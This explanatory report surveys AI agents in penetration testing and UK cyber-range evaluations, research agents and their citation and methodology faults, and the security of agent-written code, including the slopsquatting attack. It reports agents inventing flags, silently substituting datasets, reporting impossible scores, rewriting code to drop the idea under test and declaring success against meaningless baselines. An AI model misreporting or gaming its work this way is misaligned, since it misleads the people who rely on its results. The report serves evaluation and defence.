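Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 to address this. It estimates how hard each route is from the number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the space left in the context window and the past success of similar attempts. It can then drop a route before wasting the whole run on it. The system took over four of the five machines in the simulated network, while earlier systems managed two at most. But its designers chose the tests, so the result needs independent confirmation.

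Agents also claim successes they haven't had. To prove it has solved a puzzle, an agent must report a flag, a secret string hidden in the target. Peng and colleagues found that eight of the 13 specialised systems reported an invented flag at least once, often after mistaking some other string for the real one. Switching to a stronger model didn't stop this. When a puzzle required the agent to combine several flaws, 83% of attempts stalled before completing the chain. In about 57% of attempts to use a publicly known vulnerability, the agent identified the right vulnerability but could not build a working exploit.

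Some failures may be limited to older models. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) found in *From Capabilities to Performance* that every system they tested failed to intercept traffic between two machines, a task that requires quick reactions to a changing network. The systems used models such as GPT-4, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### The UK's simulated networks

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones to measure how far a model can carry a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent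 that completes only part of the attack still receives a score. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones range, in three of ten runs. A newer version finished it in six of ten runs the following month, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The improvement could be luck, because with so few runs, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

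These ranges were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models initial access. It then built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no planted route through it. The agent has to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research department's Windows machines.

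Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The models devised experiments, applied what they had learned on one system to another, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

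That is hard to reconcile with some recent assessments of the field. In a survey covering work up to June 2026, He and colleagues call long attacks on realistic company networks largely unsolved, and Deng and colleagues think fully autonomous testing is still far off. Both may still be right about live networks, but the best models are now much more capable than the systems these papers examined.

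Zero Energy was easier to attack than a defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. However, better scaffolding or a larger budget might improve the results, and AISI regards them as a lower bound. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

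### Why puzzle, range and network scores differ

Security puzzles usually follow the capture-the-flag format. Somebody has planted a flaw, so the agent can assume that a solution exists, and it can stop when it finds the flag. On a live network, most machines may have no usable flaw, and nothing marks the end of the job. The agent also has to divide its time among thousands of targets.

In the ARTEMIS study, the agent's supervisor, notes and sub-agents added almost nothing on single puzzles but helped a great deal when it had to keep track of a large network for hours. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4.

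The models also ranked differently on the puzzles than on the network. CyAgent solved 35% of Cybench with Claude Sonnet 4 and did better with GPT-5, but on the network it did slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4. Lin and colleagues ran each combination on the network only once, so this reversal is weak evidence about the models, but it is a reason not to choose an agent for a live test by its puzzle score.

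Simulated networks can mislead too. Incalmo, a system designed for attacks across many machines, succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated company networks, according to He and colleagues. But it found nothing at the university, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid sequence of tasks. Another system, PentestAgent, completed 74.2% of the tasks in its designers' test set but only 21% of those in a shared one. Designers naturally build tests around the problems they have in mind, and their agents then do well on those problems.

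Some high scores may come from memory, because puzzle solutions often appear online and can end up in a model's training data. The CTFusion benchmark detected 71 cases of memorised solutions, and success fell by 29% after its designers removed them. To limit this problem, Bouchari and colleagues chose puzzles without public solutions and solved them by hand to see where the agents went wrong. The score of 19 out of 30 in their study was well below the near-human results that others had reported.

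Results also depend on the target's defences. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an alarm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

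A live network can be an easier target than a range, though. Every professional at the university found at least one critical vulnerability, and many of the findings were default passwords or services that required no login. The Centre notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. An agent that fails on a well-built range could still do serious damage to an organisation that has neglected basic security.

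### Flaws in real software, and false reports

Agents also search published software for unknown flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used programs. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in AISI's tests, the model found and exploited vulnerabilities on its own when testers directed it to and gave it network access. These tests offer some outside support for the model's ability, but someone still has to examine a program to confirm a particular flaw in it.

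XBOW, the company behind the web puzzles that Deng and colleagues used, sells an autonomous penetration-testing agent. In 2025 it reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Those companies decide which reports are valid, so the ranking is a form of outside confirmation. However, XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the ranking doesn't show how often the agent was wrong. Scientific comparisons are scarce, and none of the 81 papers that He and colleagues surveyed tests a dedicated commercial product on a shared benchmark.

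False reports are a particular problem for open-source projects, where a few people, often volunteers, must review reports from strangers. A model can write a convincing report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to confirm that the flaw doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor ones, many written with AI.

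The fewer flaws a program has, the larger the share of an agent's reports that are false alarms. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 places in a program, finds half of the real flaws and raises a false alarm in 1% of the sound places. If the program has 20 real flaws, the agent reports ten of them along with about ten false alarms, so about half of its reports are right. If earlier reviewers have left only two flaws, the agent reports one of them and still raises about ten false alarms, so only about one report in 11 is right, even though the agent is as accurate as before. This may be why an agent that does well on a neglected network can be a nuisance to a carefully maintained project.

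Developers can reduce the burden by making the agent prove a flaw before reporting it. OpenAI's Codex Security, originally called Aardvark, first tries to trigger a suspected vulnerability in a sandbox. AWE, a research system for testing websites, tests each attack in a real browser. According to He et al., this check removes reports of attacks that look correct but fail when run. ARTEMIS also had such a check, but two of its 11 reports were still false.

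## What do research agents do, and can their results be trusted?

People use the name "research agent" for three different kinds of system. A deep research agent searches the web and writes a report with citations. An AI scientist system comes up with an idea, runs experiments on a computer and writes a paper about them. A laboratory agent plans physical experiments, which people or robots carry out.

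Research agents all produce claims about the world. A user can run a coding agent's tests or try out a security agent's exploit, but checking a research claim may take as long as doing the research. Readers therefore judge quality by indirect signs, such as citations or peer reviewers' approval, and much of the evidence on research agents concerns how reliable those signs are.

### How a deep research agent writes a report

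Outsiders can't see inside commercial deep research products, so the clearest descriptions come from open-source systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three systems that led one open-source ranking in May 2026.

Each of them divides the work among several agents. A planner or an orchestrator (the agent in charge) first splits the user's question into parts. Searchers then look up web pages for each part and condense them. Researchers turn this material into notes with citations, and the orchestrator assembles the notes into a report and edits it. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the report one chapter at a time. Some systems save money by using weaker models for the earlier steps. MS-Agent, for example, searches with GPT-5 nano and orchestrates with GPT-5.

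As a result, the agent that finishes the report may be working from notes on summaries of the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. Suppose a page reports that a drug relieved headaches in a trial of 40 adults. The searcher's summary omits the size of the trial, and the researcher's note says only that the drug relieves headaches. The orchestrator merges the note with a sentence about children from another page and cites only one of the two pages. The final sentence makes a claim that neither page supports, even though no single step looks seriously wrong and nobody has planted a prompt injection.

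### Do the citations hold up?

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because the page doesn't support the sentence. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often the pages don't exist. They tried to open every link in the answers that ten commercial systems gave to the same 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy meant the page had once existed, and without one they counted the address as invented.

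In reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, 18.5% of the links were dead and 13.3% looked invented. The reports averaged 113 links, so about 15 per report looked invented. Reports from OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 41 links. About 10% of these were dead, but only 3.5% looked invented, or one or two per report.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a single search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's links. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than the average single-search model. The archive also misses some real pages, which would make them look invented, although Rao and colleagues think their rates are more likely too low than too high.

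Invented links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model, and GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano had more trouble because it kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

A working link shows that a page exists, but the page may not support the text that cites it. To check this, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to several public products in August 2025. They split each answer into statements, downloaded the sources and had a language model judge whether each source supported each statement. For questions on debated topics, they also checked whether the answer gave both sides.

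| Product | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement | Debate answers giving only one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
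| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

These numbers are less precise than they look. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 checks). About 15% of the links wouldn't load, often because of a paywall, so statements citing those pages could be counted as unsupported. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

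DeepTRACE's worst result, that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's answers had no support, is hard to take literally. The answers averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant to the question, and about six citations, three or four of them accurate. If the 97.5% were right, there would be only one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to be attached to irrelevant statements, which DeepTRACE describes as mostly introductory or closing remarks. GPT-5's lead is probably large enough to remain despite such problems.

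Rankings also change between studies. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which came out two months before the DeepTRACE data, found that Perplexity's citations were notably more accurate than OpenAI's or Gemini's. OpenAI's product has changed since then and the two studies measured accuracy differently, so neither ranking is a good guide to the products on sale now.

Accurate citations can't fix the one-sided answers. One of the questions was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent could give ten well-sourced reasons and leave out the evidence on the other side, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal the omission.

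To find the step at which errors enter a report, Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent on 20 research tasks and compared them with the material that agent had received. Agents that condensed one page at a time rarely made errors. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the extracts it copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise several pages at once. The researcher agents in the three systems made errors in 47% to 71% of their sentences.

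Many of those errors never reached the reader, because the orchestrator doesn't use everything it receives. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the necessary citations were missing or incomplete. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it extracts from the sources instead of notes raised the share of properly supported claims by 5%. This study also relies on a model as judge, which agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

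### How an AI scientist system produces a paper

The best-known AI scientist system is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the system. The user names a machine learning topic, and the system writes a growing list of ideas. It searches an academic database and discards ideas too similar to existing work.

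It then writes code to test an idea and runs it. In the more open-ended version, the experiments form a tree in which each branch is a program with its results. If a program crashes, the system saves the error message and may try to fix the program later. If the program works, the system draws graphs, and a model that can read images checks them for unclear labels or misleading displays. The work passes through four stages, from a first prototype to tests of which components matter. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best branch.

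Finally, the system fills in a conference paper template section by section and searches for literature to cite. An automated reviewer then grades the paper by combining five model-written reviews into one verdict.

The team submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions were written by an AI but not which ones. The system produced the ideas, code and text, and nobody edited them, but people gave it the workshop's theme, kept the most promising outputs at every stage and chose the three papers to submit. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two did not reach the threshold. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned from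 the start.

This is weak evidence of quality, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one getting in would have been about two in three (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). Lu and colleagues judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and that none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The Vector Institute, to which one of the system's creators belongs, makes a stronger claim in *The AI Scientist* (2026), calling the paper the first fully AI-authored one to clear "formal academic scrutiny".

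Lu and colleagues also report that the papers improve as the underlying models do, which would matter more than one acceptance. But the grades come from the automated reviewer. It matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do on a measure that weights accepted and rejected papers equally (66% for both), but it was much more lenient, and would have accepted 52% of the recent papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of the field, likewise finds that language models often score such work higher than people do. The trend may be real, but some of it could come from newer models writing more polished-looking papers.

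### Faults that don't show in the paper

A reviewer sees the finished paper but not the dozens of experiments behind it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, therefore tested how two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, behave while doing research. They invented a task in which a program must classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Because the task was new, no model could have memorised its solution. They designed an experiment to test for each of four faults familiar from human research.

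| Possible fault | How Luo and colleagues tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | They offered 20 datasets of undisclosed difficulty, with or without the best earlier score on each | The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it saw the scores and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list |
| Training on the test data | They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest score should not go much above 80% or 70% | Neither system did this, but both sometimes replaced the data with a smaller or home-made set |
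| Reporting the more flattering measure | They offered two equally valid measures and corrupted the data so that one came out lower | They found no deliberate selection. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first |
| Picking whichever experiment did best on the test | They took five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the worst in training looked best on the test | The AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst one 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1% |

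Picking methods by test score is the most serious of these because it can make useless methods look good. Suppose 20 methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. They will average about 50%, but the best will typically get around 59% by luck. A paper that reports only that method will seem to describe a small discovery. Human researchers guard against this by setting the test data aside until the end. In both systems, the component that chose between experiments could see the test results, so this is a design flaw that developers could correct.

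Luo and colleagues were looking for something else when they unexpectedly found that The AI Scientist-v2 had replaced datasets with smaller or invented ones. In three runs, it reported a perfect score on a test where the highest achievable score should have been about 80% or 70%. Its papers didn't always disclose the replacements.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit finished projects for the four faults. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. They tested only two systems, both running 2025 models, and inserted some of the faults by hand to have enough examples to audit.

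Trehan and Chopra (2026) report such substitutions in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They built a pipeline of six agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code doing the experiments and the writing, and tried it on four machine learning projects, three of which failed. In one of the failures, the agents were supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a new planning method. Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and rewrote the program in a simpler form that left out the idea the project was meant to test.

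The agents also tested hypotheses even when their baseline, the existing method they were trying to improve on, performed 95% below its published level, which made any comparison with it meaningless. They still reported success, partly because they judged the experiments from their own summary files instead of the raw logs.

The fourth project became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Trehan and Chopra rate the system's share of the experiments and writing at 95% or more. But people chose the idea after consulting experts, toned down the draft's claims, and noticed degenerate output that the agents had missed. These contributions were small in hours or words, but the paper might have been wrong without them.

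### Two unpublished questions

Most of these tests can't show whether an agent can make progress on a question that experts care about. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

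They prefer this to ordinary peer review because reviewers disagree so much. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers and found that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it can handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, open web access and several AI reviewers to consult.

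The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and collected reviews of their drafts by email. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold but none in the research code. Nine out of 11 of the team's own collaborators had predicted worse, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to follow. Both agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no solution of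 the type it was looking for could exist. Its grader called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Feedback didn't help. The agents' own review step didn't recommend acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

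The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the earlier agents' weaknesses. This agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best candidate or writing the paper. It did find and use realistic data, which the earlier agents had mostly failed to do, but otherwise its weaknesses were similar to theirs.

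Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the agents' final papers, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time. Trehan and Chopra had found that older models declared success too readily. Newer models may have improved in this respect, though concluding that something is impossible after a few weak tests is also overclaiming.

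Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. But both papers got clear rejections, and the AI reviewers, which had no stake in the outcome, mostly judged them inadequate as well. The study is good evidence that the agents available in mid-2026 couldn't handle these two questions, but it doesn't show how much of AI research consists of questions like them.

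### Where research agents have been useful

The strongest results come from problems where a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes variations on algorithms and keeps those that score well, and its developers report improvements on mathematical and computing problems. Agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

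In one example from alignment research, Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison. However, the researchers could measure success by how well the stronger model performed, so the agents didn't have to work out what would count as an answer.

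An automatic score lets an agent try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones with little effort. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and relied on their own judgement, which was a poor substitute. But the more attempts an agent scores in the same way, the more likely the winner was just lucky, as in the example of the 20 guessing methods. Results found this way are therefore most convincing when someone has checked the winning entry on new data or proved that it works.

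Agents have also helped people who direct the research themselves. Trehan and Chopra cite the physicist Brian Keith Spears, who reported doing six months of work in six hours with a model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Both time savings are estimates by people who had reason to be enthusiastic, and neither was measured against a comparison group.

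Even the failed projects produced some useful work. One agent in the shadow evaluations found that training a model narrowly on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which its grader considered potentially interesting. The literature reviews also impressed both graders. An agent's output may help an expert a good deal if they can recognise the useful 5%, but it may mislead a reader who trusts all of it.

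### Laboratory agents and hazardous work

Automated laboratories are older than language models. Luo and colleagues mention the "Robot Scientist", which in 2009 identified the functions of yeast genes by forming hypotheses and testing them itself. Language models have made the planning more flexible, but in most current systems people still do the physical work.

Robin, a system for finding new medical treatments, proposes a candidate drug and an experiment to test it. Human researchers run the experiment, then Robin analyses the results and suggests what to try next. A coding agent uses the same loop, but one pass of Robin's may take days instead of seconds and uses up physical materials. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes another system, in which a team of agents worked with human researchers to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes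 COVID-19.

Other systems leave less for people to do. AgentRxiv cites a 2023 demonstration of autonomous research in chemistry, and Lu and colleagues expect systems like The AI Scientist could one day run experiments in automated chemistry laboratories. But the chemistry review finds that work on autonomous agents in the natural sciences lags well behind similar work in machine learning and programming.

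Researchers worry about both accidents and misuse. Lu and colleagues list "unethical or dangerous experiments" among the risks of automating research. Luo and colleagues warn that outside machine learning, faults in an agent's methods could become safety-critical errors. They also summarise a 2025 paper in which Tang and colleagues argue that autonomous research agents have vulnerabilities of their own and propose three safeguards: human oversight, agents whose aims match their users', and feedback from the agents' environment.

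The measurements don't yet test these arguments about what could happen, because Luo and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra, and Kirgis and colleagues all studied machine learning experiments run entirely on computers. Their findings are still a reason for caution. An agent that replaces a dataset without saying so produces a misleading paper, but the same behavior with a chemical could injure someone. The agents in the shadow evaluations also lost track of explicit rules over several days, and agents could lose track of a safety instruction in the same way.

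In a system like Robin, the person at the bench has a chance to notice a dangerous step before carrying it out. A fully automated laboratory would lose that check unless its designers built in a replacement. None of these studies tested whether a laboratory agent would knowingly help someone plan a harmful experiment, which depends on what the model refuses to do rather than on how often it makes mistakes.

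## Is the code that agents write safe to use?

Code that passes its tests can still be unsafe, because a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and attackers look for the others. Coding agents now pass most functional tests, which check whether a program does its job. But when researchers give agents tasks where a known security mistake is easy to make, the agents usually make it. Agents also name software packages that don't exist, and they sometimes make a test pass without solving the underlying problem.

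### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose a user asks an agent for a search box for an online shop. The agent writes a function that pastes the customer's words into a command and sends it to the shop's database. The test searches for "lamp", gets back every lamp, and passes. But nothing in the command marks which part came from the customer, so an attacker can type text that the database will treat as a further instruction, such as one to list customers' passwords. A secure version sends the customer's words separately from the command, so the database only searches for them. Both versions return the same lamps, so both pass the test.

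Some flaws are harder to spot. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to write the password check for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The secure version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in those cases. It accepted the right passwords and rejected the wrong ones, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed.

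The title refers to "vibe coding", in which users describe what they want and accept the agent's code with little or no review. These users are the least likely to notice such a flaw.

### How often agents fall into the trap

In several benchmarks, researchers now give a model a task description and run separate functional and security tests on the code it writes. The main score counts only programs that pass both sets of tests, because a program that does nothing would resist every attack.

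An early example is Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), *BaxBench*, which tested 11 models on writing 392 server programs for web applications. The models answered directly instead of working in an agent loop. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from real Python projects. The newest and broadest test is Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and creates 450 tasks by removing the code around each one at three scales (a function, whole files or a larger part of the project). The agent has to write the missing code from a description that never mentions security, and it has no internet access.

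The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Study | Model and scaffold | Works | Works and is secure | Working programs that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | OpenAI o1, no agent | 60% | about 29% | about 52% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
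| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |

The best model in the newest test, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. Results were similar on SecureVibeBench, a benchmark of 105 tasks in C and C++, where the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

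Every task in SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark involves a known pitfall, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder tasks. Much everyday code never handles a password or a stranger's input, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure.

These studies also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first written insecurely, so every original human version fails the security tests. Wu and colleagues also started from flaws in existing software. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same new tasks, which neither study did.

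The agents did best at avoiding flaws that careful coding prevents anyway. Across the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure. These tasks mostly need a local check, such as making sure that a program doesn't write past the end of the space set aside for its data. The figure was 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information, and 2.4% where it had to refuse to contact certain addresses on an attacker's behalf. The code alone doesn't show which data are sensitive or which addresses are off limits, so the agent would have to think about who will use the program and how they might abuse it.

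Thorough testing by an agent doesn't necessarily make its code safe. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a function that imports files uploaded by users. It wrote 207 lines and its own tests, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the function would create any type of program object that an uploaded file specified. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the problem by choosing a restricted version of the file reader that Kimi-K3 used.

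### Do newer models or security reminders help?

Newer models write working code much more often, but the security of that code has improved less. With the SWE-agent scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.1% compared with 18.3%). But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, averaged over three scaffolds, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

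Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. An early entry with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 55.3% of tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 7.8%. Cursor with GPT-5.5 later reached 23.5% on the combined measure, a record at the time. But Endor Labs also reports that the leading pairings of Cursor with a model score more than 60 percentage points lower on the combined measure than on function alone. If that holds for GPT-5.5, fewer than three in ten of its working solutions were secure.

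Some of these gains may not be real. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, reported that several newer agents had found traces of the official fix in their working folder or recalled it from training, which the company's earlier checks had missed. Rescoring lowered some results, but the gap between function and security remained. Memory can also make code less secure. Wu and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

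Veracode, another security company, found no general improvement either. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, the average security score across more than 100 models was 56% and stayed flat over four rounds of testing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only two points higher than GPT-5.5 overall, but 15 points higher in Python. Both companies profit from worry about insecure code, but their results agree with the academic ones.

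Reminders seem to work better than they used to. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities" and reran four of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score barely moved. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The strongest models can evidently avoid many of these flaws but don't unless someone asks. Even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure, and the reminder hardly helped with withholding information or refusing addresses.

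Earlier results were less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues' prompts already included a general security reminder when Claude 4 Sonnet scored the 11.8% in the table. Telling the model exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised that score only to 15.1%. When the model had to identify the likely risks itself, its combined score rose to 14.5%, but its functional score fell by seven points. Vero and colleagues found that a general reminder considerably improved the security of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not of other models.

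### Invented packages

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone with an email address can register an unused package name, which makes possible an attack called slopsquatting. The attacker asks models for code, notes the package names they invent and publishes malicious packages under those names. A developer who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code.

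Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large study of invented package names, testing 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they gave, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. The rates ran from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, at 4.8%. Commercial models have therefore hardly improved on the best of 2024, but the open model has caught up with them.

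All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are the most useful to an attacker, because one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. Registry rules block some names, however. Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

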